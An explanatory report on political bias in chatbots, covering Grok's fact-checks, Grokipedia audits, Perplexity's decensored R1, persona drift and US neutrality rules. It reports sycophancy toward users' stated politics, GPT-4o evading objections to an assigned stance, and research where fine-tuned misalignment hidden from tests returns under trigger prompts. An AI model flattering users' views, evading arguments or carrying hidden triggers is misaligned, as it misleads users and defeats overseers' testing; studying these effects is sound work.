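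Hagendorff partly concedes this. A conservative version of alignment might add loyalty, authority and sanctity, which are absent from developers' current guidelines. But developers could write different guidelines, so the argument shows only that a left lean is predictable under the current ones, not that it is inevitable.

Existing chatbots also contradict the stronger claim. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 usually argued only for the left while Gemini nearly always gave both sides, although both developers train their models to be harmless and honest. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a model trained as an assistant likewise gave balanced answers to all 84 prompts. However, a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, placed almost all of the model's scores slightly on the Republican side. The study argues that earlier research may have found a left lean only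 because forced-choice questions rule out balance. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 was free to give both sides in the Post's test but usually didn't. Still, the study shows that a model can be trained for harmlessness without taking the left's side whenever it answers.

### Grok's fact-checks on X

X users constantly ask Grok whether posts are true, which provides a test outside the laboratory. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests made to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. Both bots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Grok did so even though its users were disproportionately Republican and, for part of that period, its developer had told it to distrust the media.

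According to the news site Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams sees this as evidence that capable models are hard to push away from expert opinion. He argues that a chatbot that spread falsehoods would lose its users, and says that Grok's verdicts roughly match those of professional fact-checkers when Grok can search.

In a sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other (64.0%). Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. With so few posts, though, the test could have missed a gap of several percentage points.

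*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives figures from a later version of the study, which used 188 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time, and Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often (57.9%). Grok was more lenient than the volunteers who add corrections to posts through X's Community Notes. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that these volunteers had judged misleading.

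The partisan gap may arise because Republicans post more falsehoods. That would fit earlier findings from professional fact-checkers and from Community Notes, whose volunteers also flag Republicans more often, as Indicator reports. Users' choice of posts could also contribute. Rand notes that Republicans were about twice as likely to be the target of a request. More requests alone would not raise the share of Republican posts rated false, but that share would rise if users picked the most doubtful Republican posts and a more ordinary selection of Democratic ones.

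Grok may also have reacted to who was posting. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a speaker's party changed models' judgements of identical content. Its own experiment kept the claims the same and changed the poster's job. One openly published training recipe made models more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point. None of seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed that suspicion. The experiment did not include Grok, and a party label may have a larger effect than a job. Giving Grok the same posts from accounts marked as Republican and Democratic would show how much of the gap comes from the label.

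Grok relies on other people's reporting to check facts. A conference paper, *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, found that Grok's verifications are least accurate when a piece of misinformation first appears and improve as experts weigh in. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), based on about 130,000 posts, found inaccurate and conflicting fact-checks in a fast-moving war. A model that distrusted established sources in order to find the truth would lose the expert commentary and news reporting that make its later answers more accurate.

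Other chatbots need similar help. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The models struggled even when they could reason and search the web, but did better when given evidence that someone had selected. Whoever selects the evidence then has a good deal of power, so the problem of choosing sources remains.

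Users often can't tell which sources Grok has chosen. Wack and Warren used Claude to classify Grok's answers to a sample of requests from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. Grok did not dismiss every post. Of the posts to which it gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true, and the share stayed between 49% and 58% on every named topic from religion to science. Perplexity's search model reached the same verdict in about four in five of a sample of these cases, but two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

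### Grokipedia

Writing an encyclopedia article leaves Grok more choices than fact-checking a post, such as which facts to include and how to describe them. xAI launched Grok's encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "an extension of legacy media propaganda".

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. They had four models, including Grok, rate each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). All four judges rated fewer Grokipedia articles than Wikipedia articles as neutral:

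| Judge | Neutral on Grokipedia | Neutral on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15% | 35% |
| Grok | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek | 84% | 90% |

The judges found bias in 39% of their ratings of Grokipedia and 29.7% of those of Wikipedia. To find the direction of the bias, Vlahos and colleagues matched each politician with experts' ratings of the politician's party on nine scales. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Wikipedia favoured politicians from parties that support LGBT equality. The nine scales explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings but only 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's, so a politician's ideology made more difference to how Grokipedia portrayed them than to how Wikipedia did.

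The size of the gap is uncertain, because Claude rated three-quarters of all articles as biased and DeepSeek about one in eight. The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When they removed the definition and repeated 100 of the comparisons, 86% of the ratings did not change. But the judges may have learned what a neutral encyclopedia sounds like from Wikipedia during pretraining, and no human readers checked their ratings.

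In November 2026, Koch and Posztos compared 1,614 American politicians' biographies in the two encyclopedias. They used a classifier that estimates, for each sentence, how likely it is that the author supports conservatives and how likely that the author supports liberals. They subtracted the second probability from the first and averaged the result over the biography to get its lean. For 1,022 politicians, they also had a left-right score based on votes in Congress, which runs from roughly −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The difference between the encyclopedias fitted this line:

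Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × politician's score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 would therefore have a Grokipedia biography about 0.18 further right than the Wikipedia version. For a strong liberal at −0.6, Grokipedia would be about 0.07 further left. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, which is why Democratic biographies barely moved on average while about nine in ten Republican ones moved right. Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grok was helping Musk's allies. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

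A sentence can be accurate and still slanted, as one of the study's examples shows. Both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". That description may be true, but "pro-life" is the term that opponents of abortion use for themselves, and the classifier rated the sentence as almost certainly written by a conservative. Fact-checking would not remove this slant. But the classifier can also misclassify a description of someone's views as support for them, so some of the measured lean may come from Grokipedia including more about politicians' positions.

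That weakness may explain why the audits seem to conflict. Koch and Posztos found that the biographies of strong liberals moved left, whereas Vlahos and colleagues found less favourable portrayals of socially liberal politicians. An article that described a liberal's positions at length and then criticised them could produce both results. The audits also used different samples, one American and one international.

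Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, the politician's name would work as a clue to the persona the model should adopt, much as "based" may have done in Grok's prompt. Other language models might do the same without any anti-woke instruction. It will remain unclear how much of Grokipedia's slant comes from xAI's aims until someone has another model write the same biographies. Whatever the cause of the slant, Grokipedia's distrust of established sources may have weakened its citations. Earlier studies reviewed by Vlahos and colleagues found poorer citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, especially on controversial subjects.

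### A narrower aim

In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. Perplexity had retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions the original avoided. R1 often refused to discuss subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors, or recited official positions. For example, when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, it ignored the question and stated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, according to Ollama's *r1-1776*.

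Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, according to *R1dacted* (2025). Perplexity then trained DeepSeek R1 on factual answers to those prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts, and that the company has not disclosed where it got them.

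This aim is much easier to check than Musk's, because a reader can see whether a model has answered a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre or changed the subject. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and other models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The test measures willingness to answer, but it doesn't establish that the answers were correct or, as Perplexity also promised, "unbiased". For example, a model can explain how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's shares without settling whether Taiwan should be independent.

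A test of this kind also has to cover several languages. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* describes a developer who gave models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government and found that whether they complied could depend on the language of the request. Perplexity's test did cover several languages, but it used a fixed list of subjects chosen by the company.

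Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested the smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 without a fixed list of topics. They got it to name subjects it might refuse to discuss, checked whether it refused them, and used each refused subject to search for more. The model proved robust to censorship in its original form. But a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to fit on cheaper hardware, again gave refusals in line with the party's position. Perplexity's training had apparently left some of the old behaviour in the weights, where a change unrelated to politics could bring it back.

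## Does an imposed disposition hold when the user or the setting changes?

Compression brought back refusals in Perplexity's model, but most chatbots face more ordinary changes. A chatbot told to be conservative will talk to progressive users, have conversations that last for hours and get tasks its developer never tried. Researchers have tested many of these changes, but often on a model's default political lean or on fictional characters, so there is less evidence about ideological instructions than the number of studies suggests.

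### Who seems to be asking

Political tests usually don't tell a model who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel varied only the asker's stated identity. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". Another presented the asker as a progressive Democrat, and the default version didn't say who was asking.

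By default, between 70% and 77% of each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The progressive sentence raised this share to between 85% and 93%. The conservative sentence lowered it to between 14% and 43%, so every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions.

The researchers also measured how far the answers moved, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the amount of one set of answers that would have to move, multiplied by how far it would have to move along the scale, to match another set. Suppose 50% of Democrats strongly support free childcare, 30% support it, 15% oppose it and 5% strongly oppose it. A model that answers "strongly support" is at this distance from them:

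(0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3) ÷ 3 = 0.25

Dividing by 3, the length of the scale, keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the model switches to "strongly oppose", the distance rises to 0.75.

On this measure, the conservative sentence moved answers 0.147 away from Democrats and the progressive one 0.011 closer, a ratio of about 13. The study's main ratio is 8 because it compares movement toward whichever party the questioner named. Neither ratio is very reliable, since both divide by a number close to zero. Averaged over four runs, the progressive sentence had no effect, while the conservative one still moved answers by 0.150.

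Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assume a left-leaning questioner, so a progressive one changes their answers little. For the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. The models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time by default, 87% for a progressive questioner and 19% for a conservative one. When asked to describe the default questioner, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of replies, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

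However, the models placed this questioner at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. They may have named the Democratic answer because they would have given it anyway. Their lean also persisted when the questioner was an ordinary American, a retiree or a student. These identities moved answers by at most 0.035, compared with 0.469 for the conservative questioner on the same questions. If the lean came mainly from assuming that the questioner was a left-leaning academic, it should have shrunk more when the questioner was a retiree.

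The models may instead have treated the sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican, a possibility the researchers discuss. They accept that instruction-following probably contributed, but object that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas models with firm political commitments should have resisted. Obedience would produce the same pattern, though, because if all six models obeyed and ended up in the same place, the one that started furthest left would have moved the most. The small effect of the progressive sentence may also reflect how little room the models had to move left.

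A better test would reveal the user's politics without attaching them to the question. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) comes close by entering partisan statements through ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asking eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT still adapted its answers to the politics it inferred, and its answers without any partisan statements were most like those it gave to left-leaning users. Obedience is a less plausible explanation here, although custom instructions are partly meant to be obeyed.

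### Users who state their politics and users who argue

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call shifts toward the political position that a user or question conveys "ideological mimicry". They tested contested terms as well as 2,700 invented user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. All eight models in this part of the analysis moved toward liberal positions for liberal users and conservative positions for conservative users. The gap between the two groups of users ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

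Stated ideology accounted for between 10% and 37% of the variation that the other attributes left unexplained, while no other attribute accounted for more than 2%. The models therefore responded mainly to what users said about their politics, and much less to whether they belonged to groups that tend to vote one way. The researchers left out a ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts. It failed to answer more often for conservative users than for liberal ones.

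Liberal cues sometimes have a larger effect than conservative ones. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put contested terms or political assumptions into the question itself, wording that favoured liberal users' side moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, compared with 0.23 points for wording that favoured the other side.

Conservatives also seem to influence models less by arguing than by introducing themselves. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), four open models debated simulated users for five turns. Users of every political orientation defended both sides of each proposition. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. When users defended the conservative side, the models ended up accepting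 left-wing users' arguments 37.0% of the time and radical right users' arguments 10.8% of the time.

Simple sycophancy doesn't explain the gap, because a model that agreed with everyone would treat the two users alike. The gap persisted when Elbouanani and colleagues replayed real online debates with both participants present. The models preferred left-wing participants in 61% of comparisons and right-wing ones in 33%. The arguments may still have mattered, since a radical right user's reasons can be more objectionable than a left-wing user's reasons for the same conclusion. The simulated users also conveyed their politics mainly through their values, which fits the suspicion that the phrase "As a conservative Republican" works partly as an instruction.

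### A prompted stance against a user who disagrees

These users were talking to models without an imposed disposition. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* used the system prompt to give the model a left-wing, centrist or conservative persona, then had the user express a different identity or opinion.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran a similar contest with real people. They recruited 616 participants, using quotas to match the UK population, and had about three-quarters of them talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes. The system prompt told GPT-4o to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far, or gave it no stance.

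When GPT-4o was not instructed to take a stance, it moved participants 0.37 points toward "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, compared with people who only recorded their own views. Arguing for "too far" therefore went against its default. When instructed to argue for "too far", GPT-4o still moved participants 0.38 points in that direction, but it moved them 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when it argued for that position.

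GPT-4o defended the two stances differently, however. When participants disagreed with "not far enough", it engaged with their reasons in 82.7% of conversations. When they disagreed with "too far", it did so in only 24.5%, compared with 91.7% when they agreed. It hedged in 89% of the "too far" conversations and changed the subject in 55%, far more often than in the other conversations. Its replies also became more similar to the user's in later turns, but the estimates for those turns are uncertain.

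A questionnaire would probably have missed this, since GPT-4o could have ticked the assigned answer without being challenged. But the prompt allowed it to back down by telling it to maintain the stance only if tenable. Frantzi and colleagues also note that widely accepted arguments for "too far" may be scarcer. They tested one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

### Over a long conversation

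As a conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model reads. A 200-word prompt makes up most of that text before the first answer, but less than 1% after 100 exchanges of 300 words. The prompt may lose some influence as a result, though influence isn't proportional to length. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Sycophancy may make this drift worse.

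In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied much longer conversations. They used system prompts to have seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. They then cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one, to compare early answers with late ones.

The characters faded, and the models moved back toward how they answered without a persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the default had fallen by 41%. The characters faded faster when users wanted practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when users interviewed them. They faded less in larger models, but they faded even in the largest.

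By analogy, the effect of a conservative system prompt might weaken and the model might drift back toward its default lean, especially during ordinary work. Few users would see the full drift, because the test conversations were longer than 99.99% of the real conversations in a large collection. A political stance may also last longer than a character's way of speaking, since a model can keep the opinion without the voice.

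Some evidence suggests that political positions are fairly stable when nobody has imposed them. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through several stages of role-play in 20 scenarios. Their lean changed by an average of only 0.61 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the fourth. Grok moved most, 8.44 points to the right. In the conversations between people and models in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), both sides changed their stance less often as the conversation went on, and seldom after about 20 turns.

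A model's default persona can also shift with the type of conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models stayed close to their assistant persona during coding and writing but moved away from it in conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI. Those conversations had at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in much longer coding sessions and found substantial drift in some models. One model hardly changed, while others drifted almost immediately. Replacing older parts of a session with a summary, known as compaction, did not reliably restore the original persona.

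Software can also lose the system prompt partway through a conversation. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines such a failure in AI agents, where the conversation still contains the persona but the prompt no longer assigns it. This complicates tests that remove the prompt, because unless the test starts a new conversation, the model can still read its earlier conservative answers and may imitate them, much as it imitates examples in few-shot prompting.

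### When the context resembles the training data

After a developer retrains a model to remove an unwanted disposition, tests can miss behaviour that remains. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that several remedies appeared to remove emergent misalignment, but the broad misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the training data.

In their simplest example, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and zero for one bored on a road trip.

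The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers in the training data. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code almost never misbehaved on the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers like Python code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

The result was milder in the experiment most like a correction, in which researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. The misalignment rate fell to near zero on standard questions and to 0.41% with the coding prompt. At 0.41%, or about one in 250 such conversations, a popular chatbot would still misbehave often.

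Some of the triggers resembled xAI's instructions to Grok. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code using inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model won't show it when the prompt is absent. They used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the model gave misaligned answers when its system prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". It did so especially often when the prompt combined two lines that xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, one about not being afraid to offend and one about reflecting the tone of a post.

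Neither prompt had this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code. In GPT-4.1, at least, the lines caused misalignment only if training had already made the model susceptible. This is a reason to doubt xAI's claim that its fault was independent of the underlying model, but it doesn't refute it, because Grok is a different model and was replying to threads in which people were goading it.

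Even an instruction against a behaviour can trigger it. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time when given the inoculation prompt. They also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied greatly between training runs, and when a different inoculation prompt was used in training, only very similar wording triggered the behaviour.

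A clean test result is therefore informative only about prompts like those in the test. If a model gives no bad answers in n independent attempts, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about:

3 ÷ n

For eight questions asked 100 times each, the limit is 3 ÷ 800, or about 0.4%. It doesn't apply to a ninth question or a different system prompt. Someone testing a supposedly corrected chatbot should also try the system prompts, formats and subjects involved when it went wrong, and give the same prompts to a model that never had the problem. Outsiders can rarely do this thoroughly, because they don't know what was in the training data.

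The same could happen with a political disposition. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on angry conservative replies to social media posts, then corrects it with balanced answers to ordinary questions. The chatbot might set out both sides when a user asks about free childcare, but attack the idea when replying to a post. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a political lean of this kind, so it is unclear how common such a split would be.

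### The same character from a prompt and from training

A trained character seems to hold up better than a prompted one when a user tells the model to drop it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Open Character Training*, using 11 characters such as sarcastic, loving and secretly malicious. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. They then trained three small models to prefer answers that a larger model had written in character, followed by training on 12,000 texts in which the models described themselves or talked to themselves.

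The researchers gave the models 500 ordinary requests, with added instructions to stop role-playing and answer according to their real identity. A classifier predicted which character had written each answer. Models given a character only by a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Models trained to have a character kept it more reliably on average. Activation steering, which adds a pattern to a model's internal activity, worked well in two models and poorly in the third.

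In a second test, the untrained model answered first, the user said "Tell me more", and a trained model continued. The classifier's F1 score, which combines how often its guesses are right with how many cases it catches, was between 0.86 and 0.95 for fully trained models and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only on the larger model's answers. A trained character can therefore persist after an out-of-character reply, but how well it persists depends on the training.

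The comparison is slightly biased against prompting, because a prompted model has an explicit role that it can reasonably drop when a user asks, whereas a trained model has no such role in its instructions. All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none of the characters was political.

Elbouanani and colleagues trained models on political text and then tested them with different users. They fine-tuned copies of two Qwen models on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of 52,304 articles. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. In the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and almost nothing with Grokipedia. The training affected how, over a five-turn conversation, the models treated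 the people they were debating. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained to be conservative would keep its opinions when a progressive asked for them.

The style of the training text can also affect how stable a trained lean is. Graham and colleagues trained right-leaning models on different styles of text. Swapping the order of the options changed the usual choice of the model trained on chatbot-style answers on 23% of questions, compared with 40% for the model trained on academic prose. The chatbot-style model also chose the left-leaning option less often, 33% of the time instead of 42%.

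The table below compares the two methods. "No direct test" means that no experiment imposed a political disposition by that method and then made that change to the user or setting.

| What changes | Disposition from a prompt | Disposition from training |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt disappears | Gone in a new conversation; earlier answers may preserve it in an old one | Remains in the weights |
| The question's wording or format | Most models failed when Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions | GPT-4.1 was far less consistent after right-leaning training than after left-leaning training (Graham and colleagues) |
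| The topic | Can spread, but right-leaning economics examples had almost no average effect elsewhere | Often spreads, less so when other data dilutes the political examples |
| The user disagrees | GPT-4o still argued its stance on feminism but often evaded objections (Frantzi and colleagues) | Grokipedia changed whose arguments models accepted (Elbouanani and colleagues); no direct test of whether trained opinions survive |
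| The conversation grows long | Fictional characters fade over 100 rounds (Luz de Araujo and colleagues); no direct test of a political stance at that length | No direct test beyond five turns |
| The user says to drop the character | Non-political characters often disappear (Maiya and colleagues); no direct test of a political one | Non-political characters hold up better (Maiya and colleagues); no direct test of a political one |
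| The context resembles the training data | Does not apply | Hidden misalignment can return (Dubiński and colleagues); no direct test of a political lean |
| The app gives way to the API | Arya leaned right in Gab's app and left through the API, probably because of its prompt | No direct test |

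## Do instructions to be neutral work?

Developers who want to avoid taking sides often tell their chatbots to be neutral. This is also an ideological instruction, and it can be checked in the same ways as an instruction to be conservative. But it is harder to test, because people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. In two large American studies, prompts asking for balance produced answers that seemed less biased to readers or won similar approval from opposing sides. There is much less evidence on whether the balance lasts through a long or hostile conversation. Since 2025, the US government has required the models it buys to be neutral, without saying how to measure neutrality.

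### What the US government requires

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers had followed two principles. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025):

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
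- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order applies only to what the government buys. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

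The second principle is partly a disclosure rule because it makes an exception for visible judgements. Vendors can comply with it by publishing a system prompt, specifications or test results. In theory, Gab could publish the prompt that sets Arya's positions to meet the disclosure requirement. But Arya would still be hard to count as nonpartisan, and a model instructed to treat the 2020 election as rigged would still fail the truth-seeking principle.

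The order itself is not politically neutral. DEI is the only dogma it names, and all three of its examples are complaints from the right, including the Gemini images of popes and Vikings. It also treats incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" into a model as DEI. Social scientists study both, so a model that describes their research when a user asks why one group earns less than another might be following the order's truth-seeking principle but breaking its neutrality principle.

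The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out such orders, turned the principles into contract requirements that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats them almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

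For more sensitive uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency can also ask about system prompts, content filters and any changes the developer made to satisfy another government. It can request the results of bias tests, and OMB gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. But OMB doesn't define a neutral answer or set a pass mark, so officials have no common standard for judging a vendor's score.

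OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. It exempted national security systems, though it encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them too. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

### Enforcement by late 2026

If a vendor breaks the principles and fails to fix the problem, an agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. No agency appears to have done this publicly. Most of the activity has been writing and rewriting contract terms.

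Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, thinks the rules are too lenient on vendors. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate their own models and that agencies have to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most of the large developers already had contracts, including xAI, which had signed one in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency.

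Hickok's group and others complained to OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its replies about "white genocide" and the Holocaust. Those replies came from the public bot in May 2025, before the order, so they don't show how the government's version behaves. The government has not published test results that would. As of March 2026, it had taken no action on the complaint and was expanding its use of Grok.

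The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, started with strict terms and then relaxed them. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), included both principles but left out the exception for judgements that users request or can see, so a contractor could no longer have complied by disclosing a political judgement. The software trade group BSA called a later draft's implementation of the principles "infeasible". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to that draft.

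*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend it at any time. The passages Will quotes don't define what counts as ideological, which gives officials a lot of discretion.

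GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The next day, the Pentagon issued templates for applying both of the original principles and told its buyers that they must comply. But its branches can adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). A developer selling the same model to two agencies may therefore face different neutrality terms.

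In early 2026, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute about military use. Neutrality was apparently not the reason. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the Pentagon had demanded permission to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has proposed a policy that would apply beyond government contracts. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) quotes a July 2026 draft saying that undisclosed ideological steering could deceive customers, even when a company does it to comply with a state law. A company might avoid the charge by disclosing its model's aims.

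Techdirt calls the proposal unconstitutional because the Supreme Court has held that the government may not "un-bias" private expression. The site expects the FTC to pursue only answers that Trump's supporters dislike. But if the FTC applied the policy evenly, an unpublished instruction telling Grok to be "based" could be as much of a problem as an unpublished rule about diversity.

### How companies train and test for balance

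Anthropic tries to make Claude even-handed through both training and its system prompt. The company says it rewards Claude in training for answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. In another, Claude describes its role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". In the system prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to volunteer political opinions and to represent several perspectives. Anthropic says such instructions aren't foolproof but can make a "substantial difference".

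Since February 2025, Anthropic has tested its models with paired prompts:

1. Write two requests on the same topic from opposite sides. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then asking for the opposite argument.
2. Give a model each request separately.
3. Have another model check whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough. It also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused.

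The even-handedness score is the share of pairs that pass the comparison. In November 2025 Anthropic gave two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scores of about 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade its competitors' models, and had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether evading one side's request counts as bias. It probably should, because a model that writes an essay for one side and a polite summary for the other has not treated them equally.

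Paired prompts mostly measure whether a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request. A model that can do this may still take a side when someone asks for its opinion. Grok 4 scored high on this test, but when Willison asked which side it supported, it searched for Musk's views and then answered "Israel."

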